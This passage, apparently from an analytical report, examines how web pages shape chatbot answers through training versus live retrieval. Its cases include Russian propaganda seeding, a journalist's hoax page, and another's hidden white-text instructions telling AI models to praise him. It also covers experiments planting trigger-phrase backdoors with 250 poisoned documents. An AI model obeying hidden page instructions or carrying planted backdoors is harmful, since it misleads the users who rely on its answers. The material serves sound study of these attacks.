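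The second step could be wrong in either direction. Google Trends gives a topic's popularity relative to other topics, so its share of searches depends on which topics the researchers include. In their example, people search for "Trump" half as often as for the World Cup, which gives Trump 50 / 150 = 33% of searches. Adding a third topic as popular as the World Cup would cut that to 20%. People may also ask chatbots about different things than they search for on Google.

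The 18% is the weakest part of the estimate. It matches the rate in the audit by Maristany de las Casas, where two-thirds of the questions were biased or malicious. Using that audit's 11% rate for neutral questions would lower the total to about 308,000, so "at least" isn't justified. The audit also counted citations rather than false statements, so the total is a rough count of answers that cite Russian state sources. The number that misled anyone could be much smaller.

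The American Sunlight Project defined grooming by its effect on answers, but its estimate covers only the part of that effect that leaves citations, so it mostly measures retrieval rather than training.

### What Project 2026 planned

The best evidence that publishers aim at both routes is a Bloomberg investigation, *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026). It describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin disinformation. Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. Under the name Project 2026, the agency planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to attract search traffic and influence chatbots.

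| | In the leaked files | What Bloomberg confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Screenshots of a system for managing 42 websites | All 42 existed, almost all of them at one Russian internet address |
| Armenia | A proposal dated April 14, 2026 to clone Wikipedia and add pro-Russian material to the most-read pages; a target of 5,000 daily visitors within three months | Three Wikipedia-style sites registered in January, which their host suspended on June 9 |
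| Germany | A claim that 200,000 pages already existed; targets of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms a month | Nothing about the pages, because the document doesn't name the websites |
| Chatbots | An aim to influence their answers | No example of a chatbot citing or repeating the material |

The target of "training" six AI platforms a month is hard to interpret, because the agency can't train ChatGPT. It may have meant publishing pages for training crawlers, making them rank well in search, or pasting them into conversations. The planners may not have known or cared which of these would work. That possibility supports the view that publishers don't separate the routes.

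The files contain better figures for social media. The agency reported 86 million views for a made-up story about Zelensky buying his mother two Dubai apartments, and attributed 10 million of them to 19 of its own "project contractors". But views on social media aren't evidence about chatbots, and the agency has a reason to exaggerate its success because it depends on government funding.

Others soon wrote as if the plan had already worked. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, describes the campaign as "directly influencing AI outputs". UATV's *Russia building fake websites to manipulate AI systems and spread disinformation* describes a plan to poison training data, although Baker and Bengani wrote at least as much about search traffic as about training.

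### How training changes what retrieval can do

A better argument for treating the routes as one system is that the model's weights always affect whether it repeats a claim from a fetched page. Training text from years ago can therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of a page fetched today.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models 1,294 questions along with documents whose answers had been altered. When its own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Models followed documents less often when they had given their own answer a high probability, and when the false value was far from the truth. Asked without a document when a US congressman became chairman of a committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 (the correct year was 1976). It changed its answer to 1965 when the document gave that year,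 but kept 1975 when the document gave 1899. A model that has learned that the Carrow Point lighthouse dates from 1856 might therefore keep that date after reading a page that gives 1791, while a model that has learned nothing about the lighthouse is more likely to repeat the page's date.

Those models are now old, and Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer ones in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, using 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Given one sentence that contradicted the stored answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second condition, models followed the contradicting sentence less often on popular subjects. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time on the most obscure subjects and 53.8% on the best-known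 ones.

In the test that produced the 99.1%, Jeripity Venkata put the sentence in the user's message without naming a source, so the model may have treated it as something the user wanted it to assume. When the prompt told models to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence only 6–71% of the time, depending on the model. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that the effect of such conflicts depends on the task, with the largest losses on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. The 99.1% therefore doesn't mean that newer models are more gullible than Claude Opus was in 2024.

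These results support the one-system view less well in data voids, where a topic is poorly covered. When shown only the contradicting sentence, four of the five models followed it almost every time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. If a search on a poorly covered topic returns one false page and no competing pages, what the model learned in training may make little difference. Most of the Pravda links in earlier audits appeared in roughly this situation.

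Results for facts about film directors may also be a poor guide to how propaganda affects models. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models were harder to sway on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted their resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no comparable effect from how often people had edited a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, but tested mostly stable facts.

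Training may also affect which publishers a model favours. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but labels from different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models consistently preferred certain outlets, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed on the ranking. The paper suggests that shared web training data could explain the agreement, but doesn't test this. Post-training matters too, since two models built on the same Llama base had very different preferences.

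If they are right about the training data, a publisher's reputation in old text affects how much a model relies on that publisher's new pages. But an institutional name may be enough, even without a reputation. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented newspapers, government agencies, social media users and private individuals, then attributed conflicting facts about fictional subjects to them. Eleven of 13 open models favored both the newspapers and the agencies over both kinds of individual. One of the fake think tanks linked to Project 2026 is called the World Center for Strategic Studies, and a name like that could make models more likely to rely on its pages even if they have never seen it before.

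Repetition could reverse the preference. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting versions of a fact, one from a government agency and one from a social media user, then showed the user's version twice. All 13 models switched to the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points, although no second source had confirmed it. When the user's version appeared once but two users supported it, the shift was only about 6 points. So the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

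This could make verbatim copying more useful in retrieval than in training. A pipeline like Meta's removes most copies before training, but a search tool might put several in the context window. However, the experiment forced models to choose between short tables of invented facts, so the effect may be smaller with real search results. A search system could also remove duplicates.

### How a retrieved claim could reach the weights

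A claim that a chatbot finds through live search can also end up in training data. Suppose a chatbot fetches the hobbyist's page and tells a travel blogger that the lighthouse dates from 1791. The blogger publishes the date without a source, a training crawler saves the blog, and a later model learns the claim from it. Because the blogger worded the claim differently, deduplication is also less likely to remove it.

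The evidence for this loop is mostly indirect. The American Sunlight Project warns about news outlets using chatbot responses as a source but gives no example. Republished text can get around corpus filters, as Wikipedia's did with RefinedWeb. Audits by groups such as NewsGuard also publish false chatbot answers online, though with a correction next to them. None of this evidence traces a claim from a search result through a published answer and into a later model.

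An experimenter could try to trace text from search results into training data by putting the invented foghorn name, Old Marrable, on a page that only search crawlers may visit. If chatbots found the name through search and a later model produced it with search off, that model probably learned it from a republished answer or a saved conversation. But a training crawler could also have ignored the rule, or someone could have copied the page.

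A web page's content can enter training data through conversations, even if no one republishes it. If a user lets a developer train on a conversation that includes fetched text or an answer based on a search, a later model could learn from a page that no training crawler visited.

Saved memory can also make a claim found through search look like something the model learned in training, although the weights haven't changed. Some chatbots load notes from earlier conversations into new ones, so a claim that a search tool fetched in March could reappear in June with search off, after the page is gone.

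Developers can also train a model to use search by letting it run queries and rewarding good answers. They can exclude the fetched text from what the model learns to predict, but the rewards still change the weights, partly in response to the content of the pages. The model might learn to rely on certain kinds of sites without memorising any of their claims. Someone who can only chat with the model would have trouble telling this habit apart from preferences picked up in pretraining.

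### State media in the archive and in retrieval

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied both routes with the same collection of text. They measured how much state media is in data that developers use for training, then tested what happens when models retrieve it.

The researchers started with FineWeb, an English training corpus built from Common Crawl's 2013 to 2025 archives, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to mid-2024. They extracted pages from the websites of outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control state and public media. This yielded 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many are not propaganda, since the collection includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

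The 118 million captures come from 58 million unique addresses, since some pages were captured more than once. Almost all the repetition is in English, where 79 million captures come from 21 million addresses. Counting repeats makes sense for training because FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls. Training on the whole English corpus would therefore include the average state media article nearly four times.

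In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages. Multiplying the shares gives a clearer picture:

| English crawls | State media, of all pages | Controlled outlets, of state media | Controlled outlets, of all pages (calculated) | Independent outlets, of all pages (calculated) |
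|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | about 0.6% | 64% | about 0.4% | about 0.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets take up only slightly more of the corpus than in 2013, and about half as much as in early 2017, but independent state media have almost disappeared from it. Li and colleagues attribute the latest shift to publishers opting out of crawling, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. This explanation is probably right, though they inferred it from page counts. They date the shift to late 2024, but their figures for individual crawls seem to show it starting early that year.

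The 93% also depends on the labels. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year, and using the 2022 ratings instead gives a rise from 33% to 82%. The results differ partly because the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, as controlled in 2025. As a result, American outlets supply about 9.2 million of the controlled English pages, more than Russia's 8.3 million.

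State media have a much larger share in some smaller languages. They make up 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 5.3% in Arabic, with more than half in each case coming from controlled outlets. In Chinese the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in another corpus. Much of the gap is probably because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues matched the text wherever it appeared.

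For the retrieval experiment, Li and colleagues used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. A model had to say which country a territory belongs to, with the question in English or in a claimant's language. A question about Crimea, for example, came in English, Russian and Ukrainian. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, and changed which documents each model received:

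- no documents, or Wikipedia articles, for comparison
- English-language state media, which mostly target foreigners, or state media in domestic languages
- outlets only from the country whose language the question used, or a pool from all the countries that claim the territory

The English answers were scored by agreement with Wikipedia's record of who holds the territory. Retrieving Wikipedia articles improved agreement in seven of eight settings. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in eight of 16 settings, raised it in two and left it unchanged in six. The drop with state media is more informative, because Wikipedia articles would be expected to help a model agree with Wikipedia.

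To measure bias, they compared answers in the language of the country that controls a territory with answers in the other claimants' languages. If C and N are the shares of those answers that match Wikipedia's record,

bias = (C − N) / N

If 80% of answers in the controlling country's language match and 40% of the others do, the bias is (80 − 40) / 40, or 100%. The bias exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R when the only articles retrieved for each question came from the matching country's English-language media. Domestic-language media had a weaker effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the English articles may be more polarising or that models may adopt claims more readily from English text, but they didn't separate the two explanations.

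Using all the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages and less biased than using one country's outlets, but it also gave the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. A wider range of sources can therefore reduce some problems while making another worse.

The experiment shows that retrieving state media can change a model's answers, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers searched their own collection instead of the live web, and all four models date from 2024. They also didn't train models with and without the state media to compare their answers. Their work shows that the same articles are available for both training and retrieval, but it measures an effect on answers only for retrieval.

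### Why the difference still matters

Two causes can interact and still be separate. In the earlier two-by-two example, removing either cause measurably lowered the share of false answers. The mixed cases can also be sorted by whether the weights changed. Training on a saved conversation changes them, while a saved memory only adds text to the context window.

Timing can rule out one route even if the publisher wants to use both. The proposal for Armenia is dated less than eight weeks before the country's election on June 7, 2026. Even the fastest of the 2026 models listed earlier came out two to three months after its knowledge cutoff, so pages built in response to that proposal had almost no chance of reaching voters through pretraining. They could only have influenced voters through search or by attracting human readers. The German project had no such deadline, so its pages could have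 worked through both training and search.

The two routes also need different remedies. When a host suspends a website, as happened to the three Armenian sites, the pages disappear from search tools once their indexes and stored copies are updated. But a training crawler that visited between January and June may have kept its own copy, and the suspension doesn't change a model that has already learned from that copy. Removing the sites from a training corpus wouldn't stop a search tool from fetching copies hosted elsewhere.

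Counting influenced answers is still useful for regulators who want to know how many people a campaign reaches. But the American Sunlight Project's method could mislead them about whether a remedy worked. If search companies blocked every Russian state outlet, the 18% would fall sharply, and so would the estimate. Chatbots could still repeat the same claims from their weights or from unlisted copies, and the new estimate wouldn't include those answers.

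## Reputation: how fast a web page can change what chatbots say about someone

A false claim about a person can get from a new web page into a chatbot's answers in less than a day. Training can't work that fast, so when what chatbots say about someone changes within days of an edit to a website, live search is almost always the better explanation. Still, well-known writers have described such cases as changes to training data. Companies also sell services that promise to change what AI "knows" about a brand, which could mean changing either its training data or the pages it finds through live search.

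### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist, and listed some invented reporters below himself, along with some real ones who had given permission. He told the podcast host Kendra Pierre-Louis in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked about the subject. Claude reportedly did not repeat it.

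Retrieval is the only realistic explanation. The models couldn't have learned of the championship from older text, because nobody had written about it before, and the page was too new to be in any model's training data. A model might have guessed the name of a well-known journalist, but not the invented contest.

Germain had found an empty topic, or data void, which also explains why a single page on a little-visited site was enough. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic show a flat line.

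On a second page, Germain made up several traffic police officers who were famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, Pierre-Louis searched Google for "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping", and the AI summary named Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, one of the invented officers. Her query contained neither his name nor his city, so this answer was even less likely to be a guess than the one based on the first page.

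Some chatbots had noted that Germain's hot-dog article might be a joke, so he edited it to say that it wasn't satire. For a while, they seemed to take it more seriously. Answers that change to match an edit are good evidence of retrieval, but Germain reported only his impression, without a count.

However, a fast result isn't guaranteed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article ranking herself first, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks he stayed ahead mainly because his BBC article about the stunt and a few blog posts had repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. By then the void had begun to close, and the debunking may have helped the original claim rank.

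It's also unclear why Claude didn't repeat the story. It may have read the page and rejected it, searched an index that didn't yet contain it, or not searched at all. Only the first explanation would show that Claude was harder to fool.

The effect faded quickly too. When Gizmodo asked later, no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, according to Google's summary. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of famous tech journalists, with Kara Swisher first, roughly what a guess from the weights looks like. After more prompting, it linked to Germain's post and labeled the claim fake. Gizmodo suspected that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT, but the new articles about the hoax could have changed the answer without an update.

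### The same experiment under the wrong name

Security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Germain's account on his widely read blog on February 25, 2026. His post, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), begins with "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website", but nothing in the passage he quotes involves training. Gizmodo made a similar mistake when it explained the stunt by saying that companies scrape the web and feed what they find into their models.

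Germain himself compared the trick to the ways people have long manipulated search engines, and he attributed his win over Notopoulos to "search engine juice".

Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post about poisoned training data, drew a distinction between training data and retrieved text that is missing from the post's title. He described a similar trial with a comment he had written, and concluded that chatbots prioritized retrieved text over what was in their weights. Another commenter pasted an answer from Grok that listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered the hoax. The post is timestamped 7:01 and this comment 10:42, so if the pasted answer is genuine, the post reached a chatbot through search in under four hours.

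Schneier's title could still come true. Later models may well train on Germain's page, but they will probably also train on the many articles that call it a hoax. The February experiment can't show how that training will affect their answers, but someone could check by asking a later model about the championship with search off.

### Kevin Roose and the hidden text

Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, also blamed training data, and had better reason to. In February 2023 he published a strange conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, and later noticed that other chatbots were hostile to him. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports his theory that developers had trained models on his article, so the models had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot. His own account, *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?*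 (The New York Times, 2024), quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl as saying that text a model memorises is "memorialized in the language model".

This was plausible. Many outlets covered the Sydney story, so models with later cutoffs very probably trained on some of it, and training text can shape a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. But a search for Roose's name would have brought up the same coverage, and The Decoder describes no test that distinguished the effect of training from that of search.

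In a blog post, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason objected that a hostile answer reflects the words people commonly write near Roose's name, not a grudge held by the chatbot. That is a sensible objection to Roose's remark that the models "saw me as a threat", but on Bjarnason's explanation, too, the hostility came from training.

Roose could have checked where the hostility came from by asking about himself with search off, and by asking a model whose training data ended before February 2023. He could also have shown a model the same short biography under his own name and under several others, with search off. If the model judged the biography more harshly under his name, the hostility would have to come from the weights.

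Instead he tried to repair his reputation. On experts' advice, he added coded instructions to his website telling AI models to portray him favourably, along with white text that human visitors couldn't see. Within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the negative coverage unless someone asked about it. Roose admitted that he couldn't rule out coincidence, since a developer might, for example, have changed a model or its instructions that week. But if his edits were responsible, they must have worked through retrieval.

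Even a successful repair of Roose's reputation wouldn't have disproved his original theory. Flattering text in the context window can outweigh a bad reputation in the weights without changing the weights. If Roose had deleted the hidden text, the hostility might have come back.

As a test, he also claimed in the hidden text that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize "for building orphanages on the moon". ChatGPT mentioned the prize but called it humorous and untrue. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT's search tool had fetched the hidden text, because nobody else would have written that.

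Roose couldn't tell from the invented prize whether the hidden text had caused the praise. He also couldn't tell whether a more believable lie would have worked, since this one was easy for ChatGPT to reject. Another chatbot that left the prize out might still have read the page and ignored the absurd detail. A dull, harmless invention, such as the name of a childhood pet, would have been a better marker. Because Roose added favourable facts and instructions together, he couldn't tell whether the chatbots were summarising a flattering biography or following the instructions, which would be prompt injection.

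### What optimisation has achieved in tests

Companies now sell something similar as generative engine optimisation (GEO), and some of the results are more serious than the hot-dog joke. Gizmodo reports, citing Germain, that a cannabis brand got AI to call its gummies "free from side effects" and that answers about hair-transplant clinics came straight from press releases.

The number the industry likes to cite comes from an experiment in *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a question and the text of Google's top five results, and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways, for example by adding quotations or statistics, and measured the page's share of the answer. Their main measure counted the words in sentences that cited the page, giving more weight to sentences near the start.

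An unchanged page had a visibility score of 19.3, and adding quotations raised it to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%. This is the source of the claim that generative engine optimisation (GEO) can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Stuffing the page with keywords lowered the score to 17.7. When citations were added to all five pages, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115.1% and the first-ranked page's fell by 30.3%, so some sites could gain at the expense of others.

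In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that people often present the 40% figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. But Aggarwal and colleagues gave the model the page directly, so their experiment couldn't measure whether a search tool would find it. Their test on Perplexity, a commercial search chatbot, had the same limit because they uploaded the texts as files.

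The method also did not strictly require the additions to be true. In one example, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots to an article about work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. This is worrying for someone's reputation because the technique works equally well with true and made-up figures.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites for product recommendations and question answering, using more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. It measured how early the answer cited the page. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. No combination produced a significant improvement with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

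Moving the page to a better position in the context window worked much better than rewriting it. For retail products, the best rewrite moved the citation up by an average of 0.36 places, compared with 2.77 for the best change of position. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more competitors used the same method. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because a page can take up more of an answer without the model citing it sooner.

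Neither experiment required the page to compete with others for retrieval. Martinez describes one that did, SAGEO Arena, which used 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting only the body of a page reduced its presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%. A rewrite can therefore make the model that writes the answer more likely to use a page while making the search tool less likely to find it.

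Martinez splits the chance of a citation into three factors:

P(cited) = P(search runs) × P(page retrieved | search runs) × P(cited | page retrieved)

Suppose a chatbot searches the web for 42% of questions, finds a company's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page in 30% of the cases where it finds it. These numbers are invented, although the first is close to the result of one study in Martinez's survey, in which ChatGPT skipped the search in 57.8% of runs. The chatbot then cites the page in 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 1.3% of answers. Rewriting the page to raise the citation rate by 40%, from 30% to 42%, increases this only to 1.8%, while getting the page into 40% of searches increases it to 5%.

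### Evidence from live search

The largest recent study supports this emphasis on retrieval. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days to commercial questions, mostly about home internet in the US. They then asked ChatGPT's model the main set of questions again through the developer interface, which showed the results its search tool returned. All 22,315 addresses that the model cited were among those results.

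How often and how high the search tool ranked a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while features of the page itself explained 2.8%. Comparing pages within a website matters because popular sites are more likely to use the recommended tricks. Across all sites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations, but within a site they had 3.4% fewer, which was not a statistically significant difference. The only content feature still associated with more citations within a site was how well the title or a paragraph matched the questions people asked.

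Ranking well on Google may not be enough. About 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches. The effect of a good ranking may also be short-lived. Pages' citation counts in one two-week period accounted for 40% of the variation in their counts two weeks later, but only 14% ten weeks later.

All this evidence comes from small, cheap models in the developer interface, and the 32% is a correlation. It also concerns citations, which aren't the same as influence. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) examined 602 prompts, treating being cited and contributing to the answer as separate stages, and found that the two often diverge.

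A before-and-after comparison can easily make a vendor's work look more effective than it was. Martinez describes a website whose visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after some of its pages were optimised. But visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT.

### Which promises would need a new model

The weights do contain something like a brand reputation. Chen and Koudas ran essentially the test needed to check Roose's theory. They gave models without search a question, five product profiles and an outside excerpt about each product, then hid or revealed the brand names. Revealing the names lowered the internet provider Spectrum's chance of making ChatGPT's top three by 33 percentage points and raised Google Fiber's by 12, although the facts in the profiles stayed the same.

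They also found that 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands the user hadn't named weren't supported by any page it cited. They interpret this as ChatGPT naming the brands from memory. That is probably right for many of the mentions, but ChatGPT retrieved about 26 pages per question and cited three, so some of the names may have come from pages it retrieved but didn't cite.

A brand's reputation in a model's weights also affects what the model searches for. ChatGPT included a brand's name in its search queries in 67% of cases where the model already recommended that brand for the same question without searching, compared with 11% of other cases. Chen and Koudas therefore hypothesize that changing what a model has learned about a brand could also improve the brand's retrieval. They say testing this would require probing models again after updates.

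However, a chatbot that recognises a product won't necessarily mention it. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of products by name but mentioned them in only 3.32% of its answers to questions that didn't name them.

| Promise | What has to change | Does it need a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT will cite your page" | The page's place in the search results | No |
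| "Your page will fill more of the answer" | The page's text, provided the search tool retrieves it | No |
| "Chatbots will say you are the best" | The pages that come up for that question, easily in a data void and with difficulty elsewhere | No, if the chatbot searches |
| "Chatbots will recommend you without searching" | The weights | Yes |
| "AI will stop being biased against your name" | The weights; better pages can only provide evidence against the bias | Yes |

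A vendor can publish text and hope that a developer trains on it, but it can't guarantee that the text will pass filtering or affect the next model as intended. A client who has paid for the fourth or fifth promise should therefore ask for results with search off, from models released before and after the campaign. An improvement within a week is too quick to have come from training on the campaign's text.

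### Tracing a false accusation

The same tests can help someone whom a chatbot has accused of a crime. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot accused Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, of crimes that he had covered for years. His byline would have appeared beside accounts of those crimes on many pages. The mix-up could have come from training on these pages or from retrieving them in a live search. Other false accusations, such as the one behind Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT, may also have arisen without any web page containing the false claim.

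An editor asks a chatbot about Maren Oldacre, an invented court reporter, and it falsely says that she went to prison for fraud. Oldacre should first save the answer and its links, along with the exact question, the date and the model's name, because the answer may change. She should then start new conversations with any memory feature turned off.

Her question should identify her without mentioning a crime, such as "Who is Maren Oldacre, the court reporter in Carrow Point?" Asking "Was Maren Oldacre jailed for fraud?" puts the accusation into the context window. The question should include her town and occupation because another Maren Oldacre may really have gone to prison.

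She asks the question 30 times with search on and 30 with it off, preferably through a developer interface. Martinez suggests seven or eight repetitions as a starting point for measuring citations, but that is too few to detect a rare accusation. Even if the accusation never appears in 30 attempts, the chatbot could still be making it in nearly 10% of its answers.

For comparison, she asks the same question about a few invented court reporters and about real colleagues who covered similar trials. If the model's answers also contain accusations against the invented reporters, it is probably making things up based on the occupation. If they contain accusations against the colleagues but not the invented reporters, the model may be confusing reporters with the people they write about.

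| Accusation with search on | Accusation with search off | Where the fault probably is | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | In a retrieved page, or in how the model reads it | All retrieved pages, including uncited ones if a log is available |
| Yes | Yes | At least partly in the weights | Whether a retrieved page also makes the accusation |
| No | Yes | In the weights, with search currently correcting it | Products that use the same model without search |
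| No | No | Unclear: a rare answer, saved memory, a leading question, or a page or model that has since changed | The saved answer and its links |

Suppose the accusation appears in 21 of 30 answers with search on and in none with search off. The answers link to an old newspaper page with the headline "Fraudster jailed for four years" and "Maren Oldacre" directly below it. No page contains the claim that she committed fraud. The newspaper changes the second line to "Report by Maren Oldacre, court correspondent". She asks again once the search index has the new version, and the accusation now appears in 2 of 30 answers.

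The page triggered the error, but it never contained a false statement. The model misread it, and another model might read it correctly. If she had looked only for a website that libelled her, she would have found nothing and might have wrongly blamed the training data.

If the accusation instead appears in six of the 30 answers with search off, and never in answers about the invented reporters, something in the model's weights tied to her name is probably producing it. She can ask for the court and the year in several new conversations. If the details change each time, the model is probably making them up around a loose association between her name and fraud. If they stay the same, it may have learned them from a particular text, and she can search for those details online. But a model can also repeat the same invention, so consistent details don't prove that such a text exists.

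In this second case, correcting the newspaper page might remove the accusation from answers with search on but leave it in the weights. She should therefore repeat the search-off questions after the correction, and again when the developer releases a new model.

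## Planted behaviours: what text in training data can do

Text can change how a model behaves as well as what it states as fact. When it changes behaviour, it matters how long the change lasts. Writers often use "poisoning" loosely for three different things. The first is a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the question. The second is a disposition, a general tendency such as being honest or resisting being shut down, which a model might pick up from documents about how AI systems behave. In the third case, a model obeys an instruction because it has just read it on a web page.

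Backdoors and dispositions are stored in the model's weights, so they last as long as anyone runs those weights, though further training can weaken them. An instruction on a web page stops working when the text leaves the context window.

### What 250 documents did

The best-known number on this subject comes from a large experiment on data poisoning, which means deliberately placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, each containing a trigger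 phrase followed by meaningless text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of ordinary text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. To test it, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. A rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by over 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

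The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the result was much the same for both. Earlier researchers had measured poisoning as a percentage of the corpus, which would mean an attacker needs more documents as corpora grow.

Souly and colleagues explain the nearly constant number by pointing out that larger models train on more clean text, which dilutes the poisoned documents, but also learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues provide independent support for the second point in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from very little exposure.

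But this can't be the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues kept the model the same size and changed only the amount of clean text, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Dilution must therefore be weak in this experiment, probably because ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase (an extreme data void), so the model never learns from clean data to do anything else after it.

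A false claim about a real subject, such as the 1791 date for the Carrow Point lighthouse, has to compete with other text about that subject. The experiment gives no reason to think that 250 pages would be enough for such a claim, or that the number needed would stay constant as the amount of competing text grows.

### How people stretch the number

The study has four main limits. Souly and colleagues didn't try to plant false beliefs or a political slant. Their largest pretrained model had 13 billion weights, while Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many and was trained on 60 times as much text. They put the documents straight into the training data, without testing whether a crawler would find them or a filter would remove them. They also didn't show that the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

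The researchers also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, to follow a trigger. But poisoning a model this way requires access to a private fine-tuning dataset, which publishing a web page doesn't provide.

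The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* limits the finding to "every model we tested". DFRLab's report on Pravda is less careful, stating that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of "highly capable models". The experiment used small base models, and their output was fine unless someone used the trigger. A Pravda article about biolabs has no trigger and isn't meant to produce gibberish, so we can infer almost nothing from the number about how many such articles it would take to change an answer about biolabs.

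DFRLab also calls a full retrain "the only fix". Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor, and that training aimed at the behaviour nearly removed it.

In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a post on a University of Southampton blog, Sackley describes a model with "over 13 billion parameters", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion. He adds that once poisoned data enters the flow, "You can't filter them out later". The experiment used no filters, so it can't show whether that is true.

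Two of the researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, contributed a misleading example themselves. In a passage that The Independent quotes, they suggest that an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Writing the articles would be easy, but keeping 250 articles of nonsense on Wikipedia until a developer copies them would be harder. Anthropic's own account of the study makes the same point more generally. Attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text they control into the training data at all, so knowing exactly how many documents they need doesn't help them much.

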